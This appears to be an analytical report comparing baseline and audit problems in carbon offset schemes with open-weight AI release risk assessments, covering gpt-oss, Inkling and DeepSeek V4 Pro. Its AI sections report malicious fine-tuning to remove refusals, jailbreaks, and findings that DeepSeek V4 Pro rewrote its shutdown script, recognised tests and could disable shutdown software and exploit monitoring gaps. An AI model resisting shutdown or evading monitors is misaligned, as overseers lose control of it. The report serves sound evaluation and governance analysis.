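To estimate the size of the error, Badgley and colleagues copied each project's public records by hand, including its acreage, starting carbon, baseline and tree species. They first checked that they could reproduce the number of credits CARB had issued. Then they trained a classification algorithm to match each project's mix of species to a Forest Service forest type, and calculated a new average from survey plots of that type in the same region. Finally, they recalculated the credits with the new average as the floor.

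The public records were detailed enough to make an estimate for 65 projects, which had earned 102.1 million upfront credits. An estimated 30.0 million of these, or 29.4%, were excess credits, with a 90% confidence interval of 20.5 to 38.6 million. CARB holds back some credits as insurance against fires and other losses, but this reserve contained only 24.6 million in October 2020.

Individual projects varied a lot:

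- A project in the Southern Cascades, made up mostly of tanoak and Douglas fir, got about twice as many credits as it should have. CARB's average for it included ponderosa pine, which grows in drier places and holds much less carbon.
- A project in New Mexico got 4.4 million upfront credits for a forest of mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine. The rules let it enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which common practice was then zero. Compared with forests of its own kind, it was below average and should have got nothing.
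- An Alaskan project, almost all Sitka spruce, came out as 13.4% over-credited, but the interval ran from −8.4% to 36.7%. Alaska has few survey plots.
- Three projects on California's northern coast came out as under-credited. The algorithm classed them as tanoak forest, although more valuable redwood and Douglas fir may take over as they mature.

To calculate the 30 million excess credits, Badgley and colleagues assumed that every owner would otherwise have logged down to the average for similar forests, and asked only how many credits that would justify. They did not estimate how many credits were non-additional. The true excess is larger if some owners would never have logged at all, and smaller if some would have logged well below the average.

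### CARB's reply

CARB rejected the study, objecting that the new averages came from fewer survey plots, so they might be very uncertain, and that the researchers could have picked plots to get the result they wanted. It also said the researchers had looked at only one part of the rules and left out the legal and financial constraints on each owner. In CARB's view, the study compared the programme with an alternative method and did not evaluate the programme itself.

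*"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets?* (Constance Best, 2021) made the same point about small samples and suggested that the error could be as large as 100% either way. Best works for the Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group, and served on the working group that laid the basis for CARB's rules. Best also argued that carbon-rich forests are under real threat. They are rare in America because owners have usually found it profitable to log them, and an owner who doesn't plan to log today may sell to one who does.

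The objection about sample size is reasonable, but the study's confidence interval already allows for sampling error, and even its low end is 20.5 million credits. Using fewer plots also doesn't always make an average less certain, because plots of the same forest type differ less from each other. Picking plots selectively is a real danger in general, but here the algorithm chose them by species, and the researchers published their code and data. The legal and financial constraints can't have made much difference to the credits if nearly every project ended up at the floor.

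Best's point about future owners is harder to answer, because the study assumed that owners would log. But the point concerns whether a forest was at risk, not whether CARB compared it with the right kind of forest. Even if every carbon-rich forest were at risk, a tanoak forest would still need a baseline based on tanoak.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what "additional" means. ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations* prints a letter from the agency (CARB) to ProPublica, which had reported on the study before publication. The letter states that any increase above CARB's baseline is additional and that courts have upheld this definition. If additionality just means being above the baseline, no study could show that the baseline was wrong. A court ruling that CARB was entitled to adopt the rule doesn't show what the landowners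 would have done without the credits.

### Whether management changed

Satellite images offer a different kind of evidence, because they show what happened to the trees. Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits of California*, studied all 37 improved forest management projects within California. Three of the researchers had also worked on the over-crediting study. They compared the projects with three control groups:

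- private forest within two kilometres of each project;
- all private forest in the wider coastal or interior region;
- patches of forest with similar temperature, rainfall and productivity.

Before the programme began, the coastal forests that later became projects and the forests around them were both gaining about 1% more carbon each year. For the 16 projects that had started by 2014, the researchers could also compare the years before and after enrolment. The rate of carbon gain did not rise significantly in any of these projects, and it fell significantly in ten. The projects probably didn't cause the fall, since growth slowed across northern California in the same years. Harvesting did not fall significantly.

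They also looked at which land the owners had enrolled. Green Diamond, a timber company, drew the boundary of its project around stands that were 35% tanoak and 4% redwood by carbon. Its other land was 18% tanoak and 25% redwood. Redwood is worth much more as timber, so the company got credits for not cutting trees that it had less reason to cut. A company that logs for a living can thus enrol the part of its land that it was least likely to log. This weakens a point in a research brief from the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment, which treated it as somewhat reassuring that project owners included timber companies as well as conservation groups that would be unlikely to log.

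*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* cites an analysis of 90 projects across the United States with a similar result. The analysis compared the projects with control land and found no statistically significant evidence of additionality in their first five years.

Coffield and colleagues' carbon maps end in 2017, three years after the last of the 16 projects began, so these results cover only a short period. Satellites also underestimate carbon in very dense forest. Kurt Krapfl argues in *The science behind improved forest management approaches in the carbon market* that years of little harvesting often come just before a major harvest, since trees gain value as they grow. If so, an owner's recent behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened next. Krapfl works for ACR, one of the registries that handle California's projects. He was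 replying to a different study and defending ACR's own method, which doesn't use regional averages.

Krapfl may be right that it takes decades to tell whether an owner would have logged, but CARB doesn't wait that long to issue the credits. Coffield and colleagues found that a project's first batch was on average 26.5 times as large as the number it earned in each later year. Buyers can therefore use most of the credits to justify emissions long before anyone can tell.

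CARB has updated its averages since the first projects enrolled, and researchers have proposed better ones. EDF's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* describes a method that accounts for both geography and tree species. A 2025 state law, AB 1207, changes how offsets fit under the state's cap on emissions. The California Forest Carbon Coalition, an industry group, was still commenting on draft regulations in May 2026.

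### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The choice of comparison matters here too, because an AI release looks safer when compared with models that are already dangerous. OpenAI published its comparison along with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the models refused harmful requests. Those figures are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights, so the OpenAI team trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist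 questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, with access to a computer terminal. They call the whole process malicious fine-tuning.

The team had in mind an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the result with two groups of models:

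- **Closed:** OpenAI's own o3. For biology they used a version that doesn't refuse, to represent an attacker who gets past o3's safeguards. For cybersecurity they used the ordinary version, since it hardly ever refused.
- **Open:** DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, all without malicious fine-tuning. They also tested a product from Perplexity that apparently combines a DeepSeek model with web browsing.

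In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how rarely written down, but lower on the other three internal tests. It was generally the strongest open model, though its lead varied by test. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and was within the margin of error of all three rivals on long written answers about biological threats. On a new test of troubleshooting real experiments, it was significantly ahead of all three rivals, even before the extra training.

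SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, no model completed any task without hints. The team attributed most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too early.

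### Two claims from one set of tests

In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the web page that announced the paper on 5 August 2025, OpenAI says that the fine-tuned model performs worse than o3. It also says that gpt-oss may add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but does not substantially advance the frontier. Both claims are about capability, but they support different conclusions about risk.

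The comparison with o3 is useful because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss is weaker than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it should be below that level too. This is an argument about absolute risk, and it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The SecureBio results also make the comparison in biology closer than the word "worse" suggests.

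But the comparison doesn't show that attackers could already do as much with o3. The public could use o3 only behind OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could withdraw it. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, and nobody outside OpenAI could download it. An attacker who couldn't get past the safeguards might gain a lot from gpt-oss even though it is the weaker model, so a low score relative to a closed model can't show that a release adds little risk.

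The comparison with open models is the right one for that purpose, since an attacker can download those models and remove their safeguards too. But it covers only biology; for cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. They therefore had good evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 at hacking, but they didn't measure how much it added to what people could already download.

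For the biology comparison, OpenAI's team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so the rivals' worst-case scores were probably higher than the ones in the paper. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was. The error was to OpenAI's disadvantage, as the team point out, whereas the errors in California mostly favoured the claimant. The team also admit that more data or better tools might have got more out of gpt-oss, in which case its worst-case score is too low, an error in OpenAI's favour.

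OpenAI's assessment is strong for a voluntary one by a company with a product to launch. OpenAI tested the model that an attacker would use, and it published results less flattering than its summary, such as those from the troubleshooting test. The threat soon proved realistic. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since the release. They criticise the decision to release the model for relying on a baseline that keeps changing and on OpenAI's internal standards, with no outside oversight.

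The claim has also shifted a little. The 2025 abstract ended by saying that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version presented at a conference in 2026, Wallace and colleagues say the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. But the tests measured capability, and the paper lists other things that could affect harm, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or run.

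Both comparison groups are now out of date. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. OpenAI has since launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A new open model could be far more capable than gpt-oss and still be weaker than OpenAI's best closed model, so that comparison is much less reassuring today than the comparison with o3 was in 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that, with a rolling baseline, a series of small steps could take open models to a high level of risk.

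### One score, three differences

Suppose a developer has a candidate model that scores 60 on a test of dangerous capability. The developer can compare it with three things:

| Compared with | Score | Difference | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model | 58 | +2 | What the release adds to what anyone can download |
| Best closed model | 70 | −10 | How far the candidate is behind the strongest AI |
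| People without AI | 20 | +40 | How much the candidate could help someone who has no AI at all |

All three differences are correct. Using the same measurements, a developer who wants to publish can say that the model is ten points behind the leader, and a critic can say that it triples the score of people without AI.

The differences also depend on how the developer treats the other models. If the developer fine-tuned the candidate but not the open rival, and fine-tuning would have raised the rival from 58 to 63, the fair difference is −3, not +2. If the closed model's safeguards limit a typical attacker to a score of 35, the candidate gives that attacker 25 points more than the closed model, although its test score is ten points lower.

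Using several tests creates another problem, because the closest open rival may differ from test to test. Suppose the candidate scores 60 on both planning and troubleshooting. One open rival scores 59 on planning and 40 on troubleshooting, and another scores 40 and 59. The developer can truthfully say that on each test some open model comes within a point of the candidate, even though no single open model comes close on both. The developer has in effect compared the candidate with a model that doesn't exist, much as CARB compared wet forests with an average of wet and dry ones. The AI comparison is easier to defend, because an attacker can use one model for planning and the other for troubleshooting. But that takes more skill than using one model for everything, and the people who most need help may not have that skill.

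### Fixing the comparison before the test

Both fields could reduce these problems by choosing the comparisons before anyone sees the results, then reporting all of them. An AI developer would publish which models it will compare with, which tests it will use, and whether the rivals will get the same tools and fine-tuning as its own model. If a strong rival appears after testing has started, as happened to OpenAI, the developer can add it and say so, but it can't drop the others. The report would then give the +2, the −10 and the +40 together, each with its margin of error.

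A forest project would report how its carbon compares with the regional average, forests of the same type, neighbouring land and the owner's other land. In the Southern Cascades, an ordinary forest in the wet district would be 28.7 tonnes per acre above the regional average but level with its own district. A regulator who saw both figures would know that most of the apparent benefit came from the choice of comparison. The regulator could issue credits for only the smallest difference, although this would underpay some owners who would otherwise have logged. Coffield and colleagues show that the approach is practical. They reported results for three control groups, and the results broadly agreed, so it is hard to argue that the researchers picked a convenient group.

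Fixing the comparison in advance is not enough on its own. CARB published its averages before owners enrolled, so owners could tell which land would beat them. AI developers also know roughly how their rivals score on public tests, so they could commit in advance to a list of comparisons that suits them. Badgley and colleagues' averages didn't have this weakness, because CARB had never used them to issue credits and no owner had chosen land to beat them. Regulators could get a similar advantage by letting someone with no stake in the outcome add a comparison after the application comes in.

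## Who checks the developer's figures, for Indian wind farms and for Inkling

Checkers with no stake in the outcome are rare in both fields. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, the project developer hires the auditor. For wind farms, the auditor had to judge a forecast of the developer's profits, because the case for credits depended on the project being unprofitable without them. AI developers who use outside testers also usually choose them.

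### The investment test

The CDM used an investment test to decide whether a renewable energy project was additional. The developer calculated the project's internal rate of return, the yearly percentage return implied by its expected costs and income, with and without income from credits. The developer then compared both results with a benchmark, the return investors would normally require. The project passed if its return was below the benchmark without credits and above it with them.

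Suppose the benchmark is 8%. A wind farm costs $100 million to build and can be expected to earn $10.57 million a year, after running costs, for 20 years. Its return is 8.5%, so investors would build it anyway and it should fail the test. If the developer instead forecasts earnings of $9.83 million a year, which is 7% lower, the calculated return falls to about 7.5%. Credits worth $1 million a year then raise it to about 8.8%, and the project passes. An auditor would find it hard to reject a 7% difference, since wind speeds, repair costs and electricity prices are all uncertain.

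*An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets* (Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have a reason to choose the lower forecast. A developer has to convince investors that the project will be profitable and the regulator that it won't be profitable without credits. The CDM accepted 65% of the Indian wind farms that applied and 94% of the Chinese ones. The test turned away very few Chinese applicants, though this may be because only deserving projects applied.

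The host country's government, the auditor and the Executive Board all rely on the developer's design document. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that these documents often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind the calculation. Even when a developer supplied detailed figures, registration officials had no way to verify them.

### Wind farms that would have paid anyway

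Calel and colleagues tested the outcome without estimating anyone's profits. They assembled data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM and 870 had not. They located each farm to the nearest village, estimated its output from hourly weather data and calculated its distance from the electricity grid.

They then looked for pairs of farms built in the same state and year, one with CDM support and one without. If the supported farm had a higher capacity, a windier site and a shorter connection to the grid, they concluded it must have looked more profitable to its developer. Larger wind farms are cheaper per unit of power, windier sites produce more electricity, and a shorter connection costs less and loses less power. Since a developer had built the worse farm without credits, the better one very probably didn't need them either.

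One pair comes from the state of Gujarat in 2011. A 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi had CDM support. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without it. The smaller farm was expected to produce about 5% less power for each megawatt installed, and it was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Of the 476 supported farms, 257 were better than at least one unsupported farm on all three counts. They accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. Calel and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because the method misses any farm that was better on two counts but slightly worse on the third, however profitable it was. If polluters used all the credits from the 257 farms to justify emissions, the world emitted an extra 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as seven coal-fired power plants produce in a year.

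The unsupported farms may have had advantages that don't appear in the data. For example, a factory owner might build a small wind farm to power the factory and accept a return that an outside investor would refuse. To test for such differences, the researchers repeated the comparison within single villages, among farms with turbines from the same manufacturer, and among similar types of developer, and the result held up. They calculate that a hidden factor could overturn it only if it almost perfectly matched both the CDM's decisions and which farms really needed support.

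Another possibility is that the remaining farms cut emissions by more than they were credited for, perhaps by encouraging others to build. To make up for the 257, each of their credits would have had to represent 2.12 tonnes of real reductions instead of one. Calel and colleagues calculate that those farms would need to have prompted half of all the wind power that India built outside the CDM. That can't be ruled out, but it seems unlikely.

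The test also did worse than a lottery, which would have given fewer credits to farms that clearly didn't need them. Calel and colleagues blame this mainly on the institutions. The Indian government wanted projects that contributed most to its development goals, so it often favoured large wind farms on good sites, which were also the most profitable. The Executive Board had limited staff and limited political freedom to reject the projects governments sent it. Auditors had validated all 257 farms, but the study can't show how many of them were biased, and how many were careless or unable to tell which farms needed support.

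### Beyond Indian wind

Calel and colleagues also applied their result to the whole CDM and estimated that 6.1 billion tonnes' worth of credits went to projects that didn't need them. This estimate is much weaker because it assumes that other countries and technologies resemble Indian wind farms.

A broader review for the European Commission, *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), had already reached a similar verdict. Cames, Harthan and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, examined the CDM's rules and the economics of each main type of project. They concluded that 85% of the projects they covered, and 73% of the credits those projects could supply from 2013 to 2020, had a low likelihood of being both additional and not overestimated. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits had a high likelihood. These are expert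 ratings of project types, so they don't show that any particular project was non-additional. But wind farms did badly in both studies, even though the methods were quite different.

Evidence from Chinese factories shows another way a validated figure can mislead. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025) summarises research by Chen, Ryan and Xu on manufacturers whose projects mostly recovered waste heat, saved energy or switched fuels. The firms predicted in their applications that emissions would fall by 20%. Over four years, emissions rose by 49% at registered firms and by 25% at rejected applicants.

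Chen, Ryan and Xu attribute 70% of this increase to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part in the CDM. They attribute the other 30%, or about 15 percentage points, to firms using their more efficient equipment to expand production. This split depends on their economic model, so it is less certain than the increase itself. An auditor who inspected a new heat-recovery unit could have found it working as promised while the factory grew.

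### Paying auditors differently

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in India that tested what happens when they don't. In Gujarat, the same state as the two wind farms, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

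The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant had no say.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings, about a fifth of them, at the same plants.
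- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the re-measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ, so this is a modest change for a typical plant. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report. The new system almost certainly caused the improvement, because the experiment was randomised, but the researchers introduced most of the changes together and can't say exactly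 how much each contributed.

Carbon markets could adopt all four changes, but Giles and Coglianese (2025) doubt that auditing can fix offsets. Cynthia Giles used to run enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese is a law professor. In *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets*, they argue that auditors tend to favour the developers who select and pay them, even when the auditors believe they are being fair. The projects that researchers later found to be over-credited had all passed an audit.

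The Gujarat results support their diagnosis, since the old system there failed for the same reason. The results also suggest that the bias can be corrected, at least where there is something to measure. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney to check the first one's reading, but nobody can measure what a wind farm's owner would have done without credits.

If an auditor expects a favourable report to bring $50,000 in future business, and has a 20% chance of getting caught if the report is false, the penalty must exceed $250,000 to make honesty more profitable. Assigning auditors at random brings the gain close to zero, and re-measurement raises the chance of getting caught. For a judgment about additionality, that chance is very low whatever the regulator does, because a second auditor who disagrees may just have a different opinion. Independent auditors would still help with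 the investment test, since they would have less reason to accept a pessimistic forecast, but their unbiased opinion would rest on the same uncertain numbers.

### Inkling and "material incremental risk"

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first open model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July. The next day, the company explained its decisions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

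Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. This is a marginal risk claim with a post-AI baseline. The company recognised that a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or how easy it is to customise and use, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

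The assessment had three parts. Thinking Machines first ran its own tests on weapons and cyberattacks, on a broad set of other misuses, and on harmful requests that combined text, images and audio in 17 languages. In each group, it reports, both models' results were "in line with other open-weight models". It also tried to find out how dangerous the models could become after fine-tuning, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. And it gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling:

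- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It had already stated much the same conclusion in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) on the day of the release.

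The design is good in several ways. The outside tests took place before the release, when the company could still have changed its mind, and they covered very different kinds of harm. The company also used versions with the refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards.

But outsiders can check little of the evidence. The model card has a long table of scores for reasoning, programming and other ordinary skills, but none for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for cyberattacks. Its safety scores measure how the model responds to harmful requests. On one test with adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These scores are useful to a business that wants to build a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about what an attacker who has the weights could do. In *Inkling*, a blog post published the day after the release,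 Willison (2026) remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs.

Thinking Machines reports the four outside organisations' findings only in its own words, and it doesn't say whether it paid them or how much. The card also doesn't make clear whether they could use the versions with suppressed refusals. Each organisation tested one area, and Thinking Machines combined the results and made the overall judgment. Readers therefore have to rely on the company's account to know whether FAR.AI agreed that Inkling added no material risk.

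The card gives no threshold for what counts as "material", so readers can't tell how much stronger than its rivals Inkling could have been and still have passed. Thinking Machines admits that its framework is "not a complete release standard". It plans to publish more detail, including the conditions under which it would stop a release.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats Inkling's safety conclusion almost word for word. But the smaller model needs 180 gigabytes of graphics memory in its compressed form, compared with 600 for Inkling, and can run on a single high-end chip. It also beats Inkling on some tests, including a standard programming benchmark, where it scores 80.2% against 77.6%. The company rightly says that accessibility affects risk, so a model that is about as capable and much easier to run needs its own justification for that conclusion. The card's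 table of general skills also lists Inkling among the open-weight models for comparison. If the risk assessment did the same, its baseline included a model the company itself had released two weeks earlier.

### Concordia's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek instead paid Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that helped write the framework behind its red lines, to evaluate the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings.

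Concordia tested the model through an API, so it could see the model's answers but not its inner workings. It ran the tests with and without extra guardrails, such as filters, and compared the model with the April version and three rivals: Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas it tested. The model could help people find and exploit security holes, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human scores on some tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

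The results for safeguards were less reassuring. Concordia tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adapted them to its responses. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, but DeepSeek's guardrails don't come with the downloaded weights. In tests of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. It may behave differently in ordinary use, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

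These findings are some evidence that the arrangement worked. DeepSeek paid for a report that gave newspapers an unflattering story, and could not stop its publication. Cheng Yuan, Concordia's manager for AI safety and governance, told the South China Morning Post that the independence of third parties was "key in raising trust" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). Still, a fixed fee doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because Concordia is also a consultancy, and an evaluator that embarrasses its clients may get fewer of them. The old auditors in Gujarat faced the same pressure, even though they weren't paid more for any single favourable reading.

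| | Inkling | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the outside testers | Thinking Machines | DeepSeek |
| Who paid them | Not stated | DeepSeek, with the fee agreed in advance |
| What access they had | Early access to the model | API access, with and without guardrails |
| When | Before release | Report published after release |
| Who published the findings | Thinking Machines, in summary | Concordia, in its own report |
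| Who judged the marginal claim | Thinking Machines | Nobody; Concordia compared capabilities and safeguards |

A developer could cite the last row, Concordia's comparison with the best open-weight model, as a test of marginal risk, but Concordia itself warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once people start using a model. A slightly weaker model whose refusals are easy to bypass may be more useful to an unskilled attacker than a stronger one whose refusals are hard to bypass. Concordia also did not estimate how many attackers would switch to V4 Pro from other models, or what they would have done without it.

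Concordia tested the model through an API, which leaves another gap. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model, as OpenAI's team did with gpt-oss, and fine-tuning might produce capabilities that jailbreaks don't reveal. Concordia did check its records for refusals to attempt capability tests, since refusals would make the model look weaker than it is, but that check doesn't show what the model could do after further training in biology or hacking.

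Concordia's ranking also describes November, but DeepSeek decided to publish V4 Pro's weights in August. NVIDIA's developer page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, describes the model as the official release that replaced an earlier preview. In mid-July, Thinking Machines was still comparing Inkling with Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, while Concordia used the successors to those two models. V4 Pro may also have been behind the best open model when it was released, but comparing it with later models can't show that.

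### What outsiders can check, and when

Publishing the weights makes independent checks much easier. Anyone with enough computing power can run tests the developer never tried. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't limit what they publish.

Several outside groups have tested DeepSeek's models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the original V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. FAR.AI stress-tested V4 Pro and called its built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, as Stan reports. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described tests by a Chinese AI-safety group, which found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit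 gaps in monitoring.

Outsiders can even reconstruct part of the baseline. A researcher in 2027 could still download the open models that existed on 15 July 2026, give them all the same fine-tuning and check whether Inkling was in line with them. Carbon researchers have no comparable test. Calel and colleagues had to infer what the wind farms' developers would have done from what other developers did, and published their results more than a decade after the last of the farms went up.

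The reconstruction would cover only what was available on the day of release, not what rivals were about to publish or whether attackers would have waited for it. It would also come too late to stop the release, and Thinking Machines could not recall Inkling if researchers found in October that it was far more dangerous than its rivals had been in July.

Late checks can still make developers more careful next time, provided there is a specific claim to check. If a developer publishes a biology score of 60 and outsiders measure 75 with the same method, the developer has to explain the error. If it reports only that its results were "in line" with others and that any extra risk was not "material", it can say that almost any later finding is consistent with its claim. DeepSeek's December policy partly fixes this because, according to Cheng, it requires the company's model cards to include a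 summary of outside evaluations.

### What AI evaluators could copy from Gujarat

The Gujarat reforms would suit dangerous-capability tests better than they suit additionality, because a second evaluator can repeat a test on the same model. A government or industry body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one at random to each planned release. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they used for training, and the fund would pay the evaluator a fixed fee. The developer could not choose who tested its model or offer the evaluator future business in return for a favorable result.

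The evaluator would need to test the model before release, modified as an attacker could modify it. It would need access to the weights or to a service that allows unrestricted fine-tuning, and enough money for computing. Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026, according to Stan, so outside testing before release is feasible for Chinese companies as well as American ones. The evaluator would publish its own report, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

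Re-checking is harder to copy for AI releases. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and the engineers could re-measure a fifth of the readings at modest cost. If developers planned 20 important open-weight releases a year, a fifth would be only four, and an evaluator might go years without a check. A regulator would probably have to re-check part of every assessment, such as a few randomly chosen tests. Developers would object to the delays while rivals published, and would worry about copies of unreleased weights reaching more organisations.

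Paying evaluators for agreement could also backfire. Two honest engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores from the same model, depending on how well each prompts and fine-tunes it. Evaluators paid more for matching each other would have a reason to stick to standard methods, and might miss a capability that only an unusual method reveals. It would be better to pay the second evaluator a bonus for finding something the first missed. The higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

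None of this would settle the baseline, because an independent evaluator would know no more about rivals' plans than the CDM's auditors knew about a wind developer's intentions.

Ruan and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem for carbon credits by no longer testing additionality project by project. Instead, the regulator would list the types of project eligible in each country and estimate how many of each type would happen anyway. If it expected half of a country's wind farms to need support, every eligible wind farm would get half the credits it applied for.

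In a simulation based on Chinese wind farms, with a lenient regulator and half the projects truly additional, this rule cut emissions by about 10,000 more tonnes per project each year than the existing system, while the value of credits traded fell by $485,800. The existing system did better only when its regulator was accurate and unbiased and the discount under the new rule was badly wrong. Under the new rule, however, some worthwhile wind farms would no longer get enough money to go ahead.

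An AI regulator could borrow the idea by estimating one baseline for each area of risk and updating it on a published schedule. Every developer would then measure its model against the same baseline. The estimate might be wrong, but no developer could improve its result by arguing for a different one, and evaluators could concentrate on testing the models.

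## Forecasts compared with outcomes, in avoided deforestation and GLM-5.3

The carbon registry Verra no longer lets developers of avoided-deforestation projects set their own baselines. A developer used to forecast the baseline, which is the amount of forest people would clear without the project, and earned credits for the difference between that forecast and the actual loss. Researchers later compared these forecasts with the losses in similar unprotected forests and found that most were much too high.

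In 2026, some people warned of a disaster if criminals got hold of an AI model as good at hacking as the best closed one, and others expected little to change. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to that level. The release's effect is much harder to estimate than a forest project's.

### How a forecast becomes credits

Avoided-deforestation projects, often called REDD+ projects after the UN's name for the idea, pay for things like forest patrols and help for farmers to grow more on land they have already cleared. Leaving aside leakage and the credits that registries hold back as insurance, the calculation is:

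Credits = (forecast loss − actual loss) × carbon dioxide released per hectare cleared

Suppose a forest lost 300 hectares last year. A developer argues that a new road will bring in settlers and forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares a year. With the project, the forest loses 250 hectares. If clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes, the project earns 300,000 credits a year. But if the forest would have lost only 300 hectares without the project, the project saved 50 hectares and should have earned 20,000 credits.

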